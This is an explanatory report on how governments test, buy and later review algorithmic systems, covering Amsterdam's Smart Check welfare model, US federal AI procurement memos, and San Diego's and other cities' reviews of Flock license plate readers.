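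Staff would be right on about 80 of 200 applications and the vendor promises 100, so the first condition sets the bar halfway, at 90. If the tool is no better than staff, it has about a 9 percent chance of passing by luck. If it is as good as the vendor says, it has about a 7 percent chance of failing. With a bar of 23 out of 50 applications, each of those chances would rise to nearly one in four, so a very short trial can easily mislead the city in either direction. If the tool flags 7 percent of applications, the city would have to run almost 2,900 through it to get 200 flagged ones.

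The second condition has an upper limit because the city doesn't want more investigations than it has now. It has a lower limit because the tool could otherwise pass by flagging only the most blatant cases. If the tool flagged 6 percent of applications and 45 percent of those flags were correct, it would find real problems in 2.7 percent of all applications, about as many as staff find now (2.8 percent).

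A rule like this can't anticipate everything, so the contract should name the person who applies it, preferably someone other than the manager of the trial. The investigators who decide what counts as a real problem may also be lenient towards a tool they like, or harsh on one they fear will replace them. It would help if they didn't know whether the tool or a colleague had flagged the application.

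### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam took many of these precautions with a system its own staff built. In 2019 the city's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a program to select benefit applications for investigation. Caseworkers were selecting them at the time, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigators could demand bank records or visit homes unannounced. The city hoped Smart Check would flag fewer people, be right more often, and save €2.4 million a year.

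The program scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, including their assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses they had on file. The team chose a type of model that lets people see how each characteristic affects the score. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that can stand in for them. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could have learned the caseworkers' prejudices as well as their skill.

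The city also had to decide what it meant by fair. It chose to compare the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model that show how much depends on this choice:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
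| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against people without Dutch nationality by the city's measure, in the second row, but against Dutch nationals by the measure in the third row, because its flags on them were more often wrong. If one group's applications contain more problems than another's, reducing the gap on one measure will generally widen it on another. The city argued that the harm came from being investigated for no reason, so it wanted to spread that burden evenly. This seems sensible, though someone who cares most that flags are equally reliable for every group would choose differently.

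In 2022 the team ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies think of doing, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

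To correct the model, the team changed how much each past investigation counted in its training. The team gave less weight to applications with real problems if the applicant had a non-Western nationality, and more if the applicant had a Western one. It did the reverse for applications without problems. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

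### The critics and the pilot

The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission all approved of the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and its objections persuaded them to use fewer characteristics and leave out age. In March 2022 the council called on the city to stop, arguing that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use.

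Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, pointed out that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women. He also thought it wrong in principle to judge people by predictions based on other people's past behaviour, an objection that no bias test could have resolved. Amsterdam's elected council might have debated it, but staff had planned to start the pilot in March 2023 and told council members about the project only that month.

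Before the pilot, the city claimed in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the public Algorithm Register of government algorithms, that the model was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate and treated most groups more equally. Internal tests supported both claims at the time.

In the spring and summer of 2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, instead of fewer, and was barely better at finding applications with real problems. Both of its biases had also reversed, and it was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others.

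The published accounts disagree about whether the pilot compared the model directly with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two directly. The register describes staff checking applications after the model had labelled them, and the Pulitzer Center may be referring to these checks. If so, the city was comparing the model with caseworkers' earlier results on other applicants.

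Lighthouse Reports blames the extra flags on the cut-off score. More than half of the past investigations in the training data had found something worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of applicants. A cut-off that suited the training data was probably too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could easily have raised it.

The reversed biases are harder to explain. The team might have overcorrected for nationality, but the gender gap also reversed, and the team had never corrected for gender. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones. Chance may also have played a part. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 100 people out of equal numbers of men and women, a gap of at least 22 percent in either direction would appear by chance more than a third of the time.

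### Why Amsterdam could stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias".

Groot Wassink could stop more easily than most officials in earlier cases. The pilot was small and had an end date, and the caseworkers could go back to screening applications. Because city staff had built the model, there was no vendor to compensate or argue with. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, a modest sum to write off. It had also decided what to measure before the pilot began, so nobody could easily claim afterwards that bias or accuracy was irrelevant.

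Politics also helped end the project. The childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government in 2021, and Amsterdam's critics had put their objections in writing long before the results came in. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that officials ended the project as political pressure mounted. With the same results but no critics, de Koning might well have got his extra year. The city had two clear criteria but apparently no agreed figure at which it would stop, which left room to argue for more time.

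He was right to end the live pilot. Smart Check was sending more people to investigators without finding problems more reliably, so it had no benefit to outweigh its biases. The case for abandoning the project is weaker, because a higher cut-off might have fixed part of the problem, and the team could have tested it on past applications without affecting anyone. The city instead returned to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on those human biases, then postponed it several times.

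### What American federal agencies have to ask for

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), its guidance to federal agencies on buying AI. The memo covers most of the terms described above, but it requires some and only recommends others.

| Measure | What M-25-22 says |
|---|---|
| Realistic demonstrations | Agencies should seek them where practicable |
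| Tests before award | Agencies must test proposed products as far as practicable |
| Tests on the agency's own data | Agencies must choose the data for independent evaluations, and should keep it from the vendor |
| Access | Vendors must give agencies the access and time they need to evaluate the system |
| Notice of new features | Agencies should consider requiring it |
| Return to an earlier version | Agencies may require it if a new version performs badly, and the memorandum encourages them to |
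| Criteria for ending use | Agencies should set them where practicable |
| Exit | Contracts must include protections against dependence on one vendor |

The memorandum says test data should be as close as possible to what the system will process in use, which would have ruled out something like the 50 percent fraud rate in the earlier example. An agency may let the vendor do the testing, but it must then monitor the work closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to check.

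The rules on when to stop using a system are weaker. The memorandum suggests that rising costs or falling performance might lead an agency to reconsider, but it doesn't call for a specific threshold or date. A companion memorandum directs agencies to pause or cease using "high-impact" AI that doesn't meet minimum requirements, according to the National Law Review. High-impact AI is roughly AI whose output is the main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services.

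M-25-22 also says that contracts must not stop agencies from disclosing a vendor's test methods and results internally. That helps colleagues in the same government but gives the public no right to see the methods or results.

The memorandum applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025, and to renewals after that. It excludes intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products such as word processors. It doesn't bind cities, but they can copy its terms. It seems to have remained in force in 2026. The OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026), an entry that a national contact point added to an international catalogue of AI policies in May, describes it as current guidance. The entry doesn't show whether agencies follow the memorandum, and it may not record later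 changes.

### What a public testing body can check

Many of the products that cities buy run on a large model from another company, which neither the city nor its vendor can examine closely. A public testing body can do some of that examination for them. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical weapons. It also tests how easily users can get around a model's safeguards.

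Once a company has released a model, the institute can test it much as any customer could, with its own questions and attempts to break the safeguards. If the company has made the model available for download, the institute can also run it on its own computers and modify it. Either way, the institute does not have to take the company's word for the results.

The institute depends on the developer for access to a model before release, a version with the safeguards switched off, and details of how the company trained it. British law doesn't oblige companies to provide these, so the institute gets them by agreement. A company that disliked the arrangement could give the institute less time or a more limited version. An agency about to sign a large contract is better placed because it can make access a condition of payment.

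The institute also tests for different risks from those a city needs to check. A model that can't help someone build a bomb might still tell a landlord to turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The city would have to test for that itself, using its own rules and questions from its residents.

### What the checks cost

Testing takes staff time, and small agencies have the least of it. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes to establish the right answer for each past case, 300 cases will take 100 hours. Comparing the system with current practice takes at least another 100 hours, because staff have to judge the cases again from scratch. Someone then has to interpret the results, and a town with one IT employee may have nobody with the skills to do it.

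Delay can also do harm, because if a tool would help hotline staff find children in danger, each month of testing leaves some of those children unprotected. Federal officials presented M-25-22 as a way to speed up purchases. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Yet the memorandum also asks agencies to do more testing than many did before, and an agency can't always test more and buy faster. A trial with a stopping rule is a reasonable compromise, because some people get any benefit the tool offers while the agency finds out whether it works.

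Strict terms can also drive away small vendors. Eight of the nine vendor interviewees in the FactSheet study worked for firms with 50 employees or fewer, and one firm had only one person. A small firm may have a good product but no lawyer to negotiate audit rights and no engineer to spare for a customer's test. If only large companies can meet the terms, the agency will have fewer products to choose from and may pay more.

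Agencies can reduce these costs by sharing them. Cities already borrow each other's contracts, as Chicago did for ShotSpotter, and they could also borrow audit clauses and test questions. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that the GovAI Coalition help its members exchange their experiences as buyers. One city's results won't transfer exactly to another with different residents and a different base rate, but a small town could learn from them which of a vendor's claims had failed elsewhere.

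The amount of checking can also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A town that wants software to transcribe its council meetings can try it on a few old recordings and cancel if the transcripts are poor. If it wants software to decide whose benefits to investigate, it needs the full test, and a town that can't afford one might reasonably wait for a larger city to try the software first.

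## Which reviews after purchase lead officials to look again?

When a small town waits for a larger city to try a system first, it depends on that city to keep checking the system after signing the contract. A check is more likely to change something if the people doing it can see the system's records and neither use nor sell the system. Setting a date for the check also helps, because a busy council may otherwise never get round to it. Somebody also needs the power to stop the system if the results are bad.

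### San Diego's surveillance ordinance

In 2016 San Diego installed streetlights with cameras and sensors to monitor traffic. Police began using the footage to investigate crimes in 2018, and the city turned the cameras off in 2020 amid protests. KPBS's *San Diego City Council extends deadline for approval of city's surveillance technology* (2023) reports that the council passed a law in August 2022 to control how the city acquires and uses surveillance technology. More than twenty American cities and counties have similar laws, known as surveillance ordinances.

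San Diego named its version the TRUST Ordinance, for Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology. A department that wants a new technology must hold a public meeting in every council district where it plans to use the technology. It must also write an impact report and a legally enforceable use policy. The report covers costs, risks, alternatives and other cities' experience, and the policy sets out who may use the technology and for what. The city's Privacy Advisory Board then advises the council. The council may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that civil rights and liberties will be safe, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.

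The department must then report every year on how it used the technology, whom it shared data with, what complaints it received and whether the technology worked. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) tells departments to also list software updates, including those the vendor made without asking. The board advises whether use should continue, change or stop, and the council decides. This is a form of *reauthorisation*, a scheduled vote or decision without which permission to use a system lapses or can be withdrawn.

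San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) keeps an approved policy for a new technology in force until the council modifies it, so the system stays if the council does nothing. The council set a stricter condition for license plate readers when it adopted its 2025 budget. Their continued use would depend on approval of the annual report, according to Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader*, an announcement on a city website.

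The ordinance originally gave city departments a year to get approval for technology they already had. By July 2023 they had listed hundreds of items, and none had reached the council. The mayor, Todd Gloria, proposed dropping the deadline, but the council moved it to September 2026.

### The annual review keeps the cameras

San Diego's council voted 6–3 in August 2023 to approve 500 license plate readers, against the board's advice, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). Flock supplied them as a subcontractor to Ubicquia, the streetlight company.

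For 2024, the first full year, police credited license plate readers with a key role in 294 cases and with 208 arrests. San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) also counts more than 140,000 searches, or roughly 480 for each of those cases. In their comments on the report, board members asked why there were so many searches. Officers often search for the same plate repeatedly, which may explain the total, but the report didn't give a reason.

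Police also pointed out that vehicle thefts in San Diego fell by 20 percent between 2023 and 2024. The National Insurance Crime Bureau, an industry body, counted about 17 percent fewer thefts nationwide in 2024, so most of the city's drop might have happened without the cameras.

The report also disclosed that a wrong setting had let other police forces search San Diego's data from 29 December 2023 to 17 January 2024, when police found the mistake and Flock corrected it. The city's rules barred such access. The department counted 12,914 searches, although its daily figures add up to 12,814. At most 41 of the 500 cameras were switched on at the time, so the searches can't have revealed much.

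But the department had left the episode out of its first annual report, and it didn't tell the board and the council until June 2025, 17 months after finding the mistake. Accounts also differ about who searched. The police report states that only Californian agencies had access, but KPBS's *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (2026) includes Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) among the agencies.

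On 5 November 2025 San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board advised the council to stop using the license plate readers until the police had made several changes. It wanted someone trained in cybersecurity to read the audits of Flock's security, because nobody in the city appeared to be doing so. The audit report Flock provided didn't cover privacy. The board also wanted Flock to attest in writing that no third party had seen the data without the city's knowledge. The board's *PAB Review and Recommendation of the San Diego Police Department's Amended 2025* (2025) explains that there was "no practical independent way to confirm" that no one had. The logs probably covered only the police department's own section of Flock's servers.

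A signed statement would have made it harder for Flock to claim later that there had been a misunderstanding, but the city would still have been relying on the vendor's word. The board had the right to ask questions but no way to check some of the answers.

A council committee unanimously rejected the board's advice a week later, and on 9 December the full council voted 5–3 to keep the license plate readers. The council considered 54 police technologies that night and approved 52 of them unanimously, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). The review still had some effect. Police agreed to accept or consider most of the board's recommendations, and Police Chief Scott Wahl said the department had expanded its audits and tightened its rules on sharing data, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use*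 (2025).

### What changed between June and November

On 9 June 2026 the council passed a budget that kept about $2 million for the readers. Four of its nine members had wanted to cancel the contract, according to KGTV's *San Diego City Council approves balanced budget*. The council was closing a $118 million deficit, not conducting the annual review, though news reports later described this as a vote to continue with Flock. Members argued about whether to spend the money on libraries instead. Councilman Raul Campillo called that "a false comparison" and said the readers had caught murderers in his district, according to KPBS's *Some library hours restored in San Diego budget* (2026).

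A budget vote is a poor occasion for re-examining a system, because members must decide whether something else deserves the money more. In a similar debate in Dallas in September 2026, all but three council members opposed cutting Flock's funding. The police were still about to give up 321 cameras and keep about 300, because the state had just stopped paying for some of them, according to KERA News' *Majority of Dallas City Council indicates support for keeping Flock cameras* (2026).

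In San Diego, two men sued the city in August, claiming that the readers had led police to arrest them wrongly. In another lawsuit, a man says police shot him after a misidentification. In October, Councilman Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the readers several times, withdrew his support because immigrants feared that federal agents would use them. He was the fifth council member to oppose them. Five votes were enough to withdraw permission, but the mayor supported the readers and could veto the decision, and overriding a veto would take six votes.

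The sixth vote came on 12 November, after KPBS reported on a search from August 2025. Internal investigators suspected an officer of having a sexual relationship with a woman he had met while answering a domestic violence call. They had a sergeant look up the officer's car and the woman's to see whether the readers had recorded them in the same place. The search found nothing, though the investigation later substantiated six allegations against him by other means. The department said it had used the readers in six internal investigations, one of which confirmed misconduct.

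Campillo withdrew his support the same day. The next day Gloria said he would not use his veto, and the council's president moved the annual review forward from December. On 16 November the council voted unanimously to withdraw the police's permission to use plate readers, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain*.

### Was it misuse?

The police deny that they misused the readers. Their rules allow searches for "legitimate purposes" and "official investigations", and a spokesperson argued that these cover specific allegations against an officer. The ordinance partly supports this argument, because it exempts technology the city uses to investigate its own employees.

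The defence is weaker for the woman, whom nobody suspected of anything. The exemption mentions devices such as location trackers in city equipment, and it seems unlikely to cover a private person's car. The department's annual report also describes a January 2024 order that required officers to link every search to a specific crime. Having sex on duty breaks the rules of an officer's job, but investigators don't seem to have treated this as a criminal case.

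The weekly audits police had described to the council probably couldn't have caught this. The auditor, a supervisor, checked that each search belonged to an active case, and an internal investigation is one. An auditor who shares the department's reading of the rules will pass a search the department thinks is allowed. The board's guide recommends that in most cases the auditor be someone other than a supervisor and independent of the staff under inspection.

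The police had a stronger case on usefulness. They credited the readers with helping to solve 941 cases, make 706 arrests and recover 689 stolen vehicles since 2023. As with ShotSpotter, these totals don't show how many cases police would have solved anyway. But opponents had accepted in 2025 that the readers were effective, and the lawsuits about mistaken identity were still unproven when the council voted. Council members mainly questioned what police had done with the readers and whether to believe the department's assurances. When asked at the meeting, Wahl said he didn't know why the council had been unaware that police could track people who weren't suspects.

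San Jose reacted differently to a worse case. One of its officers looked up a domestic violence victim's car and told the suspect, a relative of his, where it was. The city fired him and barred officers from searching on personal devices, but kept its cameras, according to CBS News' *San Jose police officer fired after accessing ALPR data*. It had already cut the time it stores data from a year to 30 days in March 2026. San Jose's leaders could treat the search as a crime by one officer who broke the rules, but San Diego's leaders couldn't explain their case that way because their police department insisted that the search there was within the rules.

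Politics mattered too. By November, Flock had become so unpopular that campaign mailers in a San Diego council race tried to link a candidate to the company even though she opposed it, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*. The police union had told its members in October that using Flock might "no longer be politically sustainable". Some council members may have voted with the majority on 16 November because they expected it to win.

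Campillo had asked for a suspension and an audit, and the council withdrew permission before any audit took place. The ordinance requires the council to be satisfied that civil liberties are safe. Once members no longer believed the department about that, they had good reason to stop the searches before investigating.

The cameras will stay up until the city and Flock agree on how to remove them. They are part of the streetlight equipment that the city gets from Ubicquia, and the board had complained a year earlier that the city's agreement with Flock was only an addendum to the streetlight contract. The council's decision covers every company's plate readers, so the police can't switch vendors the way Reno did when it replaced Flock with Axon.

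### What the annual review missed

San Diego's yearly review was supposed to show the council how police used the readers, but the council learned about the most important search from a reporter. This was partly because the search took place in August 2025, and the report the council used for its December 2025 vote covered only 2024.

The ordinance also has gaps. In May 2026 the board learned from a news story that the police had a contract for another product, Flock Nova, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). The ordinance doesn't cover software that police use to analyse data from technology they already have permission to use, which may be why nobody consulted the board. But combining and searching old data in new ways can reveal as much as a new camera.

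The fixed review date may not have made much difference. The council brought the review forward by a few weeks once it had the votes, and a committee had already advanced a separate proposal to cancel the contract. The ordinance probably helped more by letting council members withdraw permission without first settling what the city owed under the contract.

### Lynnwood's search logs

Lynnwood, a city north of Seattle, changed course because outsiders read its records. In January 2025 its police assured the council that nobody would use the city's new Flock cameras for immigration enforcement. The cameras started operating that summer. On 21 October the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights published a study of Flock searches in the state, using records it had obtained under public records law. According to My Lynnwood News, two out-of-state sheriff's offices had searched Lynnwood's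 data in early July and entered "immigration" as the reason.

The researchers didn't find that federal immigration agencies had searched Lynnwood's data directly. As in Waukesha County, a logged reason doesn't quite prove how officers used the data. But the police had promised that this use would not happen, and one such log entry was enough to show that they couldn't guarantee it.

Police Chief Cole Langdon cut off outside access on 29 October, eight days after the study, and then paused the whole system. On 23 February 2026, the council voted unanimously to cancel the contract. Councilmember Isabel Mata said the council "was not promptly informed of a data access breach" and that the safeguards it had heard about did not work. A bill in the state legislature might have fixed some of the problems, but she didn't think future fixes were enough for a system that had already failed.

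The evidence had been in the search records for more than three months, and interpreting it required no statistics. Researchers who study many cities have an advantage because they can learn what to look for in one city's logs and then check the others for it. Their study also affected Lynnwood's neighbours. Mountlake Terrace cancelled its contract in December 2025, and Edmonds paused its system.

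Outside researchers choose their own subjects, though, and may never study a particular town. They also depend on public records laws, so a study like this becomes much harder if a state exempts search logs from disclosure.

### Mountain View's police chief

In February 2026 Mike Canfield, the police chief of Mountain View, California, told residents that federal agencies had searched the city's plate reader data, against city policy. He had turned the cameras off after learning of outside access that the city hadn't known about or permitted. Flock has said it doesn't share data with federal agencies unless a customer authorises it.

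Mayor Emily Ann Ramos told KTVU that Canfield could pause the system but not cancel the contract (*Mountain View joins growing list of cities dumping Flock Safety cameras*). The council unanimously cancelled the contract later that month. Ramos said it would take the community some time to trust any kind of technology again. Santa Clara County, which includes Mountain View, also voted 3–2 to end its access to Flock's cameras, though its sheriff still supported plate readers.

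San Diego's police too had found, in January 2024, that outsiders had been searching their data, and they got the setting corrected the same day. The difference is that they kept using the system and left the episode out of their annual report. Their breach was apparently smaller, at least by the police's account, so switching everything off might have been excessive, but it would have been reasonable to tell the council.

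A police chief is well placed to find such a fault because he can see all the records without asking anyone's permission. But he is also the person most likely to want to keep the system. One chief's candour doesn't show what others will do, and chiefs who find a fault and keep quiet won't appear in the news.

### Audit offices

A national audit office can examine systems even when their owners don't want it to. The Netherlands Court of Audit is independent of the government and has a legal right to inspect government records. It can start a review without being asked, whereas ALPAC was created at the request of the sponsors of machine translation.

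In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a set of questions for auditing algorithms, covering who is responsible for the system, the quality of the model and its data, privacy, and computer security. In 2022 it applied them to nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using. Three met all the basic requirements, and the other six fell short in various ways. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a program that predicted where crime was likely.

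The auditors looked at whether each organisation had the system under control, not whether the system improved anything. An agency could pass with a well-documented program that makes no difference to crime. The test is still useful because an agency that has never checked for bias can't reassure anyone about it.

The court can't order an agency to stop using an algorithm; it reports to parliament, and ministers reply. The nine algorithms it audited are also a small share of those in use. In 2024 the court asked 70 government organisations about artificial intelligence and counted 433 systems in use or on trial. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. This was a different and wider group of systems, so it doesn't show that the first audit had no effect, but many organisations were evidently not checking their own systems.

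Officials can also disregard an auditor's findings, as New York's police did when they renewed their ShotSpotter contract. But an audit reliably leaves a public record that a later official or journalist can use.

### An ethics committee in the West Midlands

In 2019, West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, and the elected commissioner who oversees it set up an ethics committee for the force's data projects. The committee's members come from outside the force, and it publishes its minutes. It can advise the force to go ahead with a project, change it or drop it, but the chief constable decides.

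The committee's best-known case is a program meant to predict which people already known to police would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The Home Office funded it as part of a national project. In 2020 its developers found an error in how they had prepared the data. *Wired* reported that they had believed the program's precision was as high as 75 percent, but it fell below 20 percent once they corrected the error. The committee unanimously refused to support further work on the program in that form, and development stopped.

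This is a good result, but it is only one case, and the committee may not deserve most of the credit. The developers found the error themselves, and a program that is wrong four times out of five might not have survived anyway. No force had used it in operations, so officials had no past decisions to defend. The committee still made it harder to carry on quietly, because the developers had to explain the error to outsiders who then published their views.

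San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board also has only an advisory role. It gave negative advice in 2023 and 2025, and the council overruled it both times. Advisory committees seem to have more influence when a project is still small and its backers are unsure. That is a guess from two committees, and nobody appears to have compared many of them.

### A federal deadline

OMB memorandum M-25-21, the companion to the purchasing guidance, gave American federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum practices to their high-impact AI. The practices include testing a system before use, assessing its likely effects, monitoring its performance, training the staff who use it, and giving people a way to appeal. If a system doesn't comply, the agency has to stop using it, and no vote is required.

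In San Diego, the readers stayed in use until the council acted. The federal rule reverses this usual position by requiring the agency to act to keep the system. That should work against escalation of commitment, because the official who wants to carry on has to produce the evidence.

However, the agency mostly judges itself. It decides which of its systems count as high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or interfere with critical operations. Small pilots can be exempt. A 2024 version of the rule also let agencies ask for up to a year beyond its deadline.

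On paper, the rule has more power to stop systems than any other review described here, but it has the least evidence behind it. By the end of 2026, there was little public evidence that it had made agencies stop anything. Agencies publish inventories of how they use AI, but they write the entries themselves, so an entry that reports compliance doesn't verify it. There seems to be no official count of systems that agencies switched off for missing the deadline. Agencies may have complied, obtained waivers or classified their systems as less important, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

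### Staff who see the fault first

The people who use a system every day often know about a problem before any reviewer does, as Oshkosh's police staff did with the map. They are more likely to speak up if they won't lose their jobs for it. San Diego's ordinance bars the city from punishing employees who disclose violations, lets them sue if it does, and makes retaliation a ground for discipline.

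These protections cover reports that someone has breached the ordinance or a technology's use policy. An officer who reported that police were tracking a woman without good reason would probably be protected, but one who reported that the cameras often misread plates might not be, because a system can be inaccurate without breaking any rule. A city that wants to hear about faults would have to protect reports about accuracy as well.

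There is no sign that anyone used the protected route in the San Diego case. Officers who learned of the internal searches told their union, which had supported Flock until then. The union sent the department a letter demanding that it stop the searches and audit its past use. After the news broke, the union told its members that the city had agreed. The union was defending officers' privacy more than the woman's. It had more leverage than a single employee because it could argue that the city had a legal duty to negotiate with it over how the department monitors officers.

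It is hard to know whether whistleblower protection makes staff report more faults in automated systems, because there is no record of the reports that managers deal with quietly or of the faults that employees are too frightened to report.

### Four tests

The table shows, for each kind of review, whether the reviewers are independent, what they can see, whether the review has a date, and whether it can stop the system.

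| Review | Independent? | Access to data | Fixed date? | Power to stop use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego's annual review | Partly: police write the report, others judge it | What police report | Yes, yearly | Yes, subject to the mayor's veto |
| University researchers | Yes | Records that the law makes public | No | No |
| A police chief's own check | No | Full | No | Can pause, but not cancel |
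| Netherlands Court of Audit | Yes | Full, by law | No | No |
| West Midlands ethics committee | Mostly | What the force submits | No | No |
| M-25-21 | No | Full | Yes | Yes, but the agency can waive requirements |
| Reports by staff | No | What they see at work | No | No |

The reviews that can stop a system rely heavily on information from the people who run it, and the most independent reviewers can't stop one. But one review can supply what another lacks. San Diego's council had had the power to act for three years when a reporter gave it information, and it acted within days. Lynnwood's council could have canceled its contract at any time, but it needed researchers to read the logs.

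A city could connect the two more deliberately by having an outside auditor read a random sample of searches before each annual vote. As with the 300 test questions for a chatbot, a sample of 300 searches would probably reveal a problem that affected 1 percent of all searches. The handful of searches involved in San Diego's six internal investigations would have been much harder to find this way, among roughly 140,000 a year. The auditor would also have to look for unusual kinds of search, such as those that internal investigators had asked for.

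Nobody has shown that surveillance ordinances make cities more likely to re-examine what they buy. Lynnwood and Mountain View cancelled their license plate readers within about four months of the public learning of outside access, without waiting for an annual review. San Diego's council kept its readers for 17 months after the police admitted outside access there. The comparison is unfair to San Diego because the breaches differed and cities that cancel quickly get more attention. A proper study would follow cities with and without an ordinance over the same years.
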